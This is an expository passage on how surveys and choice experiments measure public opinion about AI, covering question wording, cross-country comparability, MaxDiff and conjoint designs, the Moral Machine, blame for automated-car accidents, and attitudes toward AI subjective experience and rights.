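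Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said "some" had and added that other leaders disagreed. But mentioning the opposing view cannot explain the whole gap, because one of YouGov's versions also did so and still found 60% support and 21% opposition. Compared with that version, support in the Rethink Priorities survey was nine points lower, opposition was four points higher, and the share taking neither side was five points higher.

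The surveys also used different panels, which could explain some of the gap. In the Sentience Institute's later comparison, Prolific respondents saw less risk from AI than another opt-in sample did. Another pair of results makes this explanation more plausible. Monmouth found 55% in favour of having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favour. That gap is larger than the one over the pause and is in the opposite direction, so differences in sample and timing can matter as much as a change of wording.

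Both polls found at least twice as many supporters of a pause as opponents. It is less certain that supporters were a majority, since 51% could easily fall below half with a different panel or wording. In 2026, 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down, but most of them chose slowing down, which is a weaker demand than a pause. The change from 51% to 77% is therefore not evidence that support for a pause has risen.

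### Comparing countries and languages

Surveys in several countries also have to keep a question's meaning the same across languages. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. Respondents chose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, and human rights ranked first in every country. According to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), Danish and Dutch respondents ranked national security above economic well-being, while respondents in the other four countries did the reverse.

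The survey also asked how far people agreed with six statements about regulation. Respondents generally rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, a result that people's tendency to agree with survey statements cannot explain. They agreed that users should have a right to complain and that governments should regulate only high-risk AI. AlgoSoc presents the results as opposition to deregulation, but someone who wanted lighter rules could also support regulating only high-risk AI.

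When researchers compare countries, asking people to choose three priorities has an advantage over asking them to rate statements. People in some countries use the ends of a rating scale more readily than people in others, whatever their opinions, but they cannot put every item in their top three.

To compare average ratings, researchers need to know how an attitude turns into an answer in each country. A simple model is:

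average answer = τ + λ × average attitude

Here τ (tau) is the answer that people with a neutral attitude give, and λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit stronger. Two countries' averages are comparable only if the question measures the same attitude in both and τ and λ are the same. If τ differs, the averages can differ even when the attitudes do not. This could happen if a translator turns "important" into a word closer to "essential", or if people in one country tend to give higher ratings. Researchers can test whether these conditions hold by asking several questions about the same attitude, but not with a single question.

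*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about how developers should adjust the output of AI models. The survey covered four goals: making answers accurate and reliable, preventing harm, correcting bias, and showing society as it should be instead of as it is. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries. Correcting bias and showing an ideal society had less support, particularly in Germany. Americans supported all four goals more strongly than Germans did.

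Jungherr and Rauchfleisch connect the higher American support to greater use of AI and more openness to technology. But Americans would also score higher on all four goals if they simply gave higher ratings to everything. In a hypothetical example, Americans rate safety 5.5 on a seven-point scale and Germans rate it 5.2. If Americans give ratings 0.5 points higher than Germans with the same attitude, the comparable American score is 5.0, and Germans care more about safety despite their lower raw average.

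The order of the goals within each country is more reliable, as is the finding that support drops more from safety to bias in Germany than in the United States, because a general habit of giving high ratings affects every goal equally. In the example, the drop is 1.0 point in Germany and 0.5 in the United States, with or without the correction. A mistranslation of one item, such as "bias", could still distort both comparisons.

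The conditions for comparing answers are more likely to fail when a survey covers more countries. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, on subjects such as military AI and AI in policing. Comparing these results would also require people in China to feel as free to criticise their government's use of AI as people in Germany do.

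In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) examined such problems through their own pilot survey. In 2023 they recruited 50 people on Prolific in each of Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. After removing careless, copied and apparently AI-generated responses, they had 282. Participants described the benefits and risks of AI in their own words and retold stories they had heard about it. All the questions were in English, but some people answered in other languages. A preliminary check of the draft had found that, in Japanese, "story" could mean either a factual event or a rumour.

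The pilot had about 47 participants per country, all fluent in English, so it could not show how opinion differed between countries. It was better suited to finding misunderstandings. Tahaei and colleagues did not measure how much such misunderstandings change survey results, but they cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The agencies' figures for the white majority did not differ in this way.

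They also reviewed 44 papers that used surveys to study public views of AI. Eleven had no author affiliated with the country studied, and 38 did not report testing their materials before collecting data. Affiliation is a crude measure of local knowledge, since an author may have grown up outside the country where they work, and some teams may have tested their questions without reporting it. Even so, asking a few people in each country to explain a draft question in their own words would cost little compared with surveying thousands who may understand it differently.

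## Rankings and choice experiments that force trade-offs

A survey question can be clear in every language and still let people support every aim at once, as Quinnipiac's questions about safety and competition with China did. Researchers have to make people choose between aims to find out which one they would give up first.

| Format | What respondents do | What researchers can learn | What they cannot learn |
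|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each item separately, for example from 1 to 7 | How strongly people support each item, if they all use the scale alike | What people would give up for it |
| Ranking | Put a list in order, or pick the top few | Which items matter more | How far apart the items are, or whether people support any of them |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the most and least important item in each of several short lists | The order of a long list, and roughly how far apart the items are | Whether people support any of them |
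| Choice experiment | Choose between options that combine several features | How much each feature changes people's choices | What people think of features the researchers left out |

### Best-worst scaling

Ranking a long list is tedious, and people may order the middle of it carelessly. Best-worst scaling, which pollsters usually call MaxDiff (for "maximum difference"), breaks the list into small sets and asks people to pick the most and least important item in each. If someone shown privacy, jobs, safety and the environment picks safety as most important and the environment as least, those two answers show how they rank every pair except privacy and jobs, which is five of the six possible pairs.

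A simple way to score an item is to count how often people picked it as most important, subtract how often they picked it as least important, and divide by the number of times it appeared. An item that appeared 1,000 times and was picked 400 times as most important and 100 times as least important scores 0.3.

Just Capital, an organisation that ranks US companies on their conduct, used MaxDiff in an online survey of 2,012 US adults in March 2026. Its report *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* (2026) lists the three highest priorities as preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Respondents also ranked the use of AI for advances in health, education and engineering above concerns about jobs and the environment. The sample was not random, and Just Capital gives no margin of error.

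A ranking cannot establish Just Capital's conclusion that public support for AI is conditional on companies managing its risks. Someone who would welcome AI with safeguards and someone who would ban it altogether can both rank preventing harm first. An item can also rank higher because it is broad. "Harm, deception and manipulation" covers three worries, so it can attract people who care about only one of them.

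### One choice task, from design to estimate

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a choice experiment on how governments should regulate AI. In December 2025, the panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents came from its opt-in online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, so the results are susceptible to the errors of such panels.

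Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

For example, respondents might choose between a national safety rule proposed by the government and an international innovation rule proposed by technology firms. They picked the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each person compared three pairs of proposals on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare, after reading a short text on AI's benefits and risks in that area. At nine pairs per person, the total is about 128,000 pairs.

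Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions, which made eight possible proposals. A computer picked the pairs at random, so safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, and were national as often as international. If people chose safety proposals more often, the other features could not be the reason.

The simplest estimate is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose:

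marginal mean for safety = safety proposals chosen ÷ safety proposals shown

A marginal mean of 50% means that the feature made no difference on average. The average marginal component effect is the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and everything else, including the rival proposal, stays the same. Researchers average this change over all combinations of the other features and over all respondents. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the measure in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). When a feature has only two versions, as here, the effect is the difference between the two versions' marginal means.

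People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, an average effect of 12.5 percentage points. These figures understate how often people chose safety over innovation, because they include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, so each proposal could be paired with seven others, three of which shared its purpose. In those same-purpose pairs, 43% of the total, people necessarily chose half the proposals. If p is the share of the remaining pairs in which people chose safety over innovation, then 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%, and p is about 61%.

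### Results in seven countries

The table gives average effects in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and "n.s." marks effects that are not statistically significant.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
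| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 (n.s.) | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Safety had by far the largest effect, and it was similar in all three areas. The other two preferences were small and varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

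Lundgren and Tallberg write that the priority for safety holds across countries, but in China and India it falls just short of statistical significance. In India, this is partly because weighting made the estimate less precise. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little education, so Dynata counted some of those respondents up to 17 times as much as the average respondent. Without weights, the preference for safety is significant in both countries.

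The overall figure also gives each country about equal weight, as SIENNA's averages did. China and India have about four-fifths of the seven countries' combined population and the weakest preferences for safety. Weighting by population would cut the safety effect from 12.5 points to about 5 and raise the preference for government over firms to about the same size, so safety would no longer clearly come first.

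Careless answers seem to have had little effect on the results. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, an instruction at the end of a long paragraph to select only "Radio" and "TikTok". If everyone who failed had chosen proposals at random, the safety effect among those who passed would have been about 20 points. Lundgren and Tallberg found only a slightly stronger effect in the attentive group, so most people who failed the check must have read the proposals. Respondents also chose the first proposal 56% of the time, a bias nearly as large as the preference for safety. This bias did not favour any feature, because each one appeared equally often in first and second place.

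Even the less popular features received average ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale. By the paper's estimates, a national innovation rule from technology firms would score about 4.5, and an international safety rule from governments about 4.8. Respondents could support both proposals in a pair but choose only one. Every proposal was a form of regulation, and the same respondents had rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at an average of 5.3 out of 7. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulation does not depend on its design. Some of this support may reflect a general tendency to agree, since Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, a difference Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how Chinese respondents use the scale. Forced choices avoid that problem, but they hide outright opposition, because someone who wanted no regulation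 still had to pick a proposal.

People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, while left–right ideology had little influence. Among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, the safety effect was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

### The logit formula and eleven ethical principles

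When options have many features, researchers usually fit a model that gives each feature a coefficient. An option's score, V, is the sum of its features' coefficients, and the logit formula turns the scores of options A and B into a probability:

P(A) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

How often people choose A depends only on the difference between the scores. People choose A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, and 73% of the time if A's score is one unit higher.

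Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, used this model to compare 11 principles that a review had found in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. They surveyed 829 people: 624 in the United States, Germany and Australia through Prolific, and 205 in China through Credamo. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system came with four randomly chosen principles, each explained in three short phrases. For example, "justice and fairness" included being able to appeal against the AI's decisions.

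The last column below shows how often people would choose a system with the principle over an otherwise identical system with solidarity instead.

| Principle | Coefficient | Chosen over solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 55.6% |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 54.4% |
| Transparency | 0.155 | 53.9% |
| Trust | 0.150 | 53.7% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.144 | 53.6% |
| Responsibility | 0.124 | 53.1% |
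| Dignity | 0.077 | 51.9% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.076 | 51.9% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | 51.2% |
| Sustainability | 0.016 (n.s.) | 50.4% |
| Solidarity | 0 | 50.0% |

Because every system had four principles, the choices show only how the principles compare with one another. Solidarity has a coefficient of 0 because it is the model's reference point, so the 0 doesn't mean that people attach no value to it. The order differs somewhat from that of the guidelines, which mention four other principles more often than privacy.

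The effects are small, so average preferences are a poor guide to what any one person will choose. People would choose a system with the four most popular principles over one with the four least popular only 64% of the time. On a typical choice, the model assigned a probability of about 51% to the system people actually picked, barely better than chance.

The results varied with the situation in plausible ways. The coefficient for avoiding harm roughly doubled in the medical setting, and justice and fairness came first for bank loans, which fits Jakesch and colleagues' results for banking.

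Differences between countries are harder to interpret. The coefficient for privacy was 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, where most other coefficients were also low. Weak preferences would produce this pattern, but so would careless answers, because random choices push every coefficient towards zero. Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform, so the effects of country and platform cannot be separated.

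The same doubt applies to the study's most striking result. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, with 47% of participants, had almost no preferences except a slight one for responsibility, which included developers accepting legal liability. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. But the survey did not ask about trust in institutions, and its only attention check came before the choices began. People who clicked through the 11 choices without reading them would also have ended up in this group.

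Carroll and colleagues advise developers of medical AI that they can give sustainability and solidarity less priority. This advice is a poor basis for a norm, though it may be commercially sound. The solidarity feature included respect for workers' rights, but participants imagined themselves as patients, borrowers or students. A patient may not consider the interests of the people who label the system's training data, and the survey did not specifically include those workers.

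### When the average and the majority disagree

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a feature can have a positive average effect even if most people prefer the opposite and everyone answers consistently. A version of their example with five people and two of Lundgren and Tallberg's features shows how this happens.

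Three of the five care mainly about safety and, all else equal, prefer national rules to international ones. The other two care mainly about having international rules and, all else equal, prefer safety. The table gives the votes for each pairing of a national proposal with an international one.

| National proposal's purpose | International proposal's purpose | Votes for national | Votes for international |
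|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 3 | 2 |
| Innovation | Innovation | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | Innovation | 3 | 2 |
| Innovation | Safety | 0 | 5 |

National rules win three of the four contests, and 60% of the group prefers them. But international rules get more votes in total, 11 to 9, because the majority gives up national rules whenever safety is at stake, while the minority never gives up international ones. Of the two remaining pairs, one has two national proposals and the other has two international ones, so each side gains five votes. In total, international proposals win 16 of their 30 appearances and national proposals win 14 of theirs. The marginal means are therefore 53% and 47%, and the average effect favours international rules by 6.7 points.

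An average effect therefore mixes how many people prefer a feature with how much they care about it. Abramson and colleagues also show how to calculate limits on the share of people who prefer a feature. Similar reasoning gives rough limits for Lundgren and Tallberg's results, assuming that everyone ranks the eight proposals consistently and prefers either safety or innovation whatever the other features are. The effect of safety is 57 percentage points (4/7) for a person who puts it above everything else and 14 points (1/7) for a person who uses it only to break ties. The effects are the same size, but negative, for people who prefer innovation.

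If s is the share who prefer safety, the smallest value that fits an average of 12.5 comes from supporters who all care as much as possible and opponents who all care as little as possible:

57s − 14(1 − s) = 12.5, so s is about 38%

If the intensities are reversed, s is about 98%. For international rules, which have an average effect of 2.9 points, s ranges from 24% to 84%. The extremes are unlikely, but the experiment alone does not show that a majority favours either feature.

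Direct questions can help show whether a majority holds a preference. The large majority for protecting the public in the Fox News poll makes it credible that most people favour safety, at least in the United States, but the same voters split almost evenly on coordinating regulation with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people tend to prefer international rules does not show that most people do.

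Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defended their measure in a reply with Bansak. Their main point, as Imai (2020) describes it in *Conjoint Controversy*, a discussion of the two positions, is that the average effect is the average change in a candidate's share of the vote when one feature changes. In the example of the five people, making a proposal international instead of national would raise its share of the vote by 6.7 points on average against a randomly chosen rival. People vote on whole packages, so strong preferences decide more votes than weak ones. Almost everyone might prefer an AI regulator with a short name, but that preference would hardly ever change a vote. Counting the people who prefer a short name would make the name look important, but its average effect would be close to zero.

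Imai finds that the two sides agree on what the average effect measures and disagree only on how useful it is, which depends on the application. A party deciding what to put in a bill has good reason to want the average effect. A government that says most citizens want international AI rules needs to know the share who want them, and should ask people directly. Neither figure shows whether a minority that cares more should prevail.

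Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Privacy came first overall, but much of its lead came from a group of 13% of participants who cared about it intensely. This group would choose privacy over solidarity 83% of the time. Another group, 32% of participants, clearly preferred justice and fairness to privacy, and the "disengaged" 47% hardly distinguished between the two. Only about a fifth of participants were in groups that leaned towards privacy over fairness.

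### What the features leave out

Choice experiments can estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another, but only if the features come in amounts. Imagine options for medical AI that differ in how many serious errors they prevent each year and how many months they delay a new system:

V = 0.04 × errors prevented − 0.1 × months of delay

Preventing ten errors adds 0.4 to the score and a four-month delay subtracts 0.4, so people would on average accept a four-month delay to prevent ten errors. This ratio would also make countries easier to compare, because if people in one country answered more carelessly, both coefficients would shrink by about the same proportion, leaving the ratio roughly unchanged.

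Neither experiment specified amounts. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose between strengthening safety and strengthening innovation, but were not told how much of either a proposal would deliver. The 12.5-point effect shows which purpose they favoured, but not whether they would accept a delay of six months or five years.

Researchers also decide which features to include. None of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals mentioned costs, penalties or competition with other countries, and respondents may have filled these gaps themselves. Someone who rejected rules written by technology firms may have assumed that nobody would enforce them, and might not have minded who wrote the rules if the proposal had guaranteed independent inspections. Carroll and colleagues' participants faced a similar gap, because a system that did not list privacy might protect it poorly or just not advertise it.

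Random combinations can be unrealistic too. Half the innovation proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment were international, whatever the proportion in real politics. Imai warns against giving every combination the same chance without justification, because the average effect can depend on the mix of combinations. That happens only if features interact, for instance if people want safety rules mainly when governments write them. Lundgren and Tallberg tested for this and found safety's effect was only about 1.3 points larger in government proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. A more realistic mix of their three features would probably have given similar results.

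Finally, the choices were hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues point out that people who say they value privacy often use digital services that put it at risk. This is a good reason not to predict sales from the experiment, but a weaker reason not to use the answers as evidence about norms. A person may use an app that leaks data because every alternative does too, and may want a privacy law for that reason.

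## Judgements on concrete cases: driving dilemmas, liability and legal status

Carroll and colleagues' participants chose between AI systems that came with lists of principles. In a vignette study, people instead judge a specific case, and the researcher infers the principle behind their judgement. This method suits people who have never thought about "accountability" in the abstract but can readily say who should pay for an accident.

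One judgement usually fits several principles. If someone says a self-driving car should hit an old man and spare a girl, they may want to protect the young, protect women or save the most years of life. If they also spare a girl rather than an old woman, gender cannot be the only reason. Researchers therefore vary the details of a case at random, as in a choice experiment, to see which details change people's answers.

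### The Moral Machine

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included babies, executives, homeless people and pets.

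*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 40 million decisions on driving dilemmas by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were made up of two on each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

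Participants most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When they had to choose between young and old characters, they spared the young about three-quarters of the time, making young characters 49 percentage points more likely to survive. They also favoured people who were crossing legally, had high status or were fit. They had weaker preferences for women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

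The participants chose themselves, many after seeing the site on social media or in the news, and the size of the sample does not correct for that. Meng's identity gives an idea of the possible error. If the correlation between taking part and sparing the young were 0.005, the size Meng estimated for reported Trump votes, the share of decisions that spared the young would be about 12 points too high, given 2.3 million participants out of roughly 5.5 billion adults. The true effect of age would be about 25 points instead of 49, although the paper's standard error is less than a tenth of a point. The preference for the young would remain, but several of the weaker preferences might disappear.

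Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by their preferences, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was weaker than average in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger preference for saving women. These comparisons are relative to the average country, so the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for the young does not mean that people there would rather save the old.

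Some of the differences correspond to social conditions. Participants from countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with high economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The patterns are also a reason not to program cars to follow local preferences, since living with inequality may have shaped the preference for high-status characters.

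### The German rule and the missing option

Germany had already taken a position on some of these choices in June 2017, when a commission appointed by the federal transport ministry set out 20 rules for automated driving. The ministry published them in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A former constitutional court judge led the commission, whose members included legal scholars, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches. In August, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

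Germany's rules put human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's participants did, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. This conflicts with the participants' strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues do not conclude that Germany should change its rule, but they warn that a government with such a rule must explain it and expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

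The conflict may come partly from the design of the website, which offered no way to say that a car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* with 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. They asked a random half whether cars should, for example, kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

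The third option may have appealed to people only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered personal features.

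In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team points out that "treat equally" could just as accurately read "kill indiscriminately", which sounds much worse. Between Bigman and Gray's first and second studies, the wording became less favourable and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. Some of that fall may have another cause, because they also switched from Prolific to MTurk and dropped the British participants.

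Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the middle, which meant no preference. The same was true for social status, although these users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. For age, most users still leaned towards the young. The website had initially placed each slider where the user's earlier choices implied it should be, which probably made the slider and dilemma results look more alike.

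The two methods therefore agree that most people don't want cars to choose victims by gender, fitness or status, which the German rule forbids. Their results differ on age. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Both this and the Moral Machine's 49-point effect can be true of the same people, though they seem hard to reconcile. If 20% always spared the young, the other 80% would only have to do so in about 68% of dilemmas to produce that effect. A person can use age to decide when a website forces a choice and still object to a manufacturer building that preference into every car.

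### Rare accidents and everyday risks

Another objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often they happen, partly because drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they had a choice. They think society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are. This supports having some rule, but a car that ignores personal features also follows one. Such a car is also easier to build, since it does not have to guess anyone's age or status.

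The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. Participants knew exactly who each character was and who would die. A real car might estimate that an object is probably a child, and that swerving would probably avoid it. Awad and colleagues say they left uncertainty out to keep the experiment manageable.

Uncertainty changes the ethical question, because cars distribute small risks among road users on every journey. For example, if a car leaves more room when overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road, the cyclist's risk of death might fall from three in a billion to one in a billion, while oncoming traffic raises the passenger's risk from one in a billion to two in a billion. The total risk would fall from four in a billion to three in a billion. Someone who would save a pedestrian over a passenger in a crash has not said how much extra risk passengers should bear to protect cyclists. To find out, researchers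 would have to include amounts of risk in the vignettes.

### Blaming and punishing machines

Researchers can study who people think should answer for an accident by describing the same harm several times, changing who was in control or who made a mistake, and asking how much blame each party deserves.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their cases, a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, respondents blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, respondents blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that if juries reason the same way, courts may put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty systems.

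*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that caused harm, even though they did not think these systems had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved. They were unwilling to let machines own assets, but a machine without assets cannot pay a fine or compensate anyone. The wish to punish may express anger about the harm more than support for a new kind of defendant.

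Legal status also matters if an AI system is the victim. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults which of nine groups, including animals, corporations and people not yet born, should have legal protection. About a third would, in at least some cases, grant legal personhood or standing to sue to AI that can feel pleasure or pain, the lowest share for any of the groups. The law could still protect AI without letting it sue, just as it can forbid cruelty to dogs without giving them that right.

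### The survey on subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gives more detail on rights and responsibilities. In May 2024, the survey team questioned 825 US adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The team invited a random selection of such researchers, but only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

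Respondents also estimated when such systems might exist. The median estimate of the probability that they will exist by 2034 was 30% among the public and 25% among AI researchers. The estimates depended heavily on the form of the question. Researchers asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%, but those asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. The public's medians were 60% and 2075. The survey team suggests that asking for a year may have produced earlier forecasts because respondents could not answer "never".

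Respondents also said how people should treat an AI system, assuming they were confident it had subjective experience. The table gives the shares who somewhat or strongly agreed.

| Such an AI system should... | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Have a responsibility to treat others well | 85% | 81% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Be cared for and protected like a pet | 55% | 48% |
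| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 49% | 35% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Be free to act without others' control | 33% | 29% |

Only the difference over computing rights was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Both groups were much more willing to give AI systems duties than rights. This does not amount to support for making the systems legally liable. A system would need property to pay damages, and the survey's examples of civil and political rights included entering into contracts, which most respondents did not support. "Accountable" could also mean that someone should switch off or retrain a system that causes harm.

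The answers about protection depend on the premise that AI can have subjective experience, which many respondents may not have accepted. Earlier in the survey, 47% of the public had said that AI would never be capable of experiences such as pleasure or suffering. These respondents may have had ordinary software in mind when answering, which could help explain why 43% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, compared with 91% for animals. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a system they believed could suffer.

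Changing the terms of a question may affect answers as much as changing its premise. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, whereas 57% of the Sentience Institute's Prolific sample supported a ban on sentient AI later that year. Even among those who took a side in the earlier survey, only 43% favoured a ban. The surrounding questions also differed between the two surveys, so the word "sentient" may not account for the whole gap.

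### An experiment on safeguards

The same survey included a vignette that tested what would make such a system acceptable. Respondents imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience. One randomly chosen group read nothing more. Another read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely, and a third read that the company had them. All three groups then said whether they supported the project.

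| Information about safeguards | Public in support | AI researchers in support |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 42% | 54% |
| The company has no safeguards | 21% | 22% |
| The company has safeguards | 48% | 56% |

On a five-point scale, average support across the two samples was about one point lower without safeguards than with them. Telling respondents that safeguards existed made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing, perhaps because they assumed that a company would have safeguards unless told otherwise. The mention of pain cannot by itself explain the drop, because both longer versions mentioned it.

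In another part of the survey, 85% of the public and 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should introduce safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience. That question did not specify whether the safeguards would protect people or the AI, so the survey team could not tell which concern lay behind the answers. The vignette in the experiment was more specific and referred to the AI's own suffering. Even so, some respondents may have opposed the project because a company that ignores possible suffering seems careless about everything else.

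Respondents in the experiment did not learn what the safeguards were, how well they worked or whether they would make the model less useful. A government could infer that many people would object to a project with no safeguards, but not what a rule should contain or how strict a legal standard they would accept.

### From blame to a liability rule

A judgement of blame concerns one past accident, but a liability rule also changes what companies and drivers do before the next one. Suppose a sensor that costs a manufacturer $200 per car would prevent a $500,000 injury that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening over the car's life. The expected harm without the sensor is $500, so the sensor is worth fitting. A manufacturer that must pay for the whole injury will save money by fitting it.

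Now suppose the driver would also have made a mistake, and a jury blames the driver for 80% of the accident and the manufacturer for 20%. If damages are split in proportion to blame, the manufacturer's expected cost is only $100, so it saves money by leaving the sensor out. The driver would have good reason to pay for the sensor, but only if they knew about it and understood the risk. Awad, Levine and colleagues' finding about shared mistakes matters for policy because the jury's view of the driver's mistake may be fair and still lead to more injuries.

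Liability rules also have to compensate victims. A driver who deserves most of the blame may be unable to pay $400,000, and a robot that people want to punish has no money. The law can require insurance, or make the manufacturer pay even if it did nothing wrong (strict liability). Respondents asked only about blame might find strict liability unfair if they see no fault in the manufacturer, but they might accept it if they knew that the victim would otherwise get nothing.

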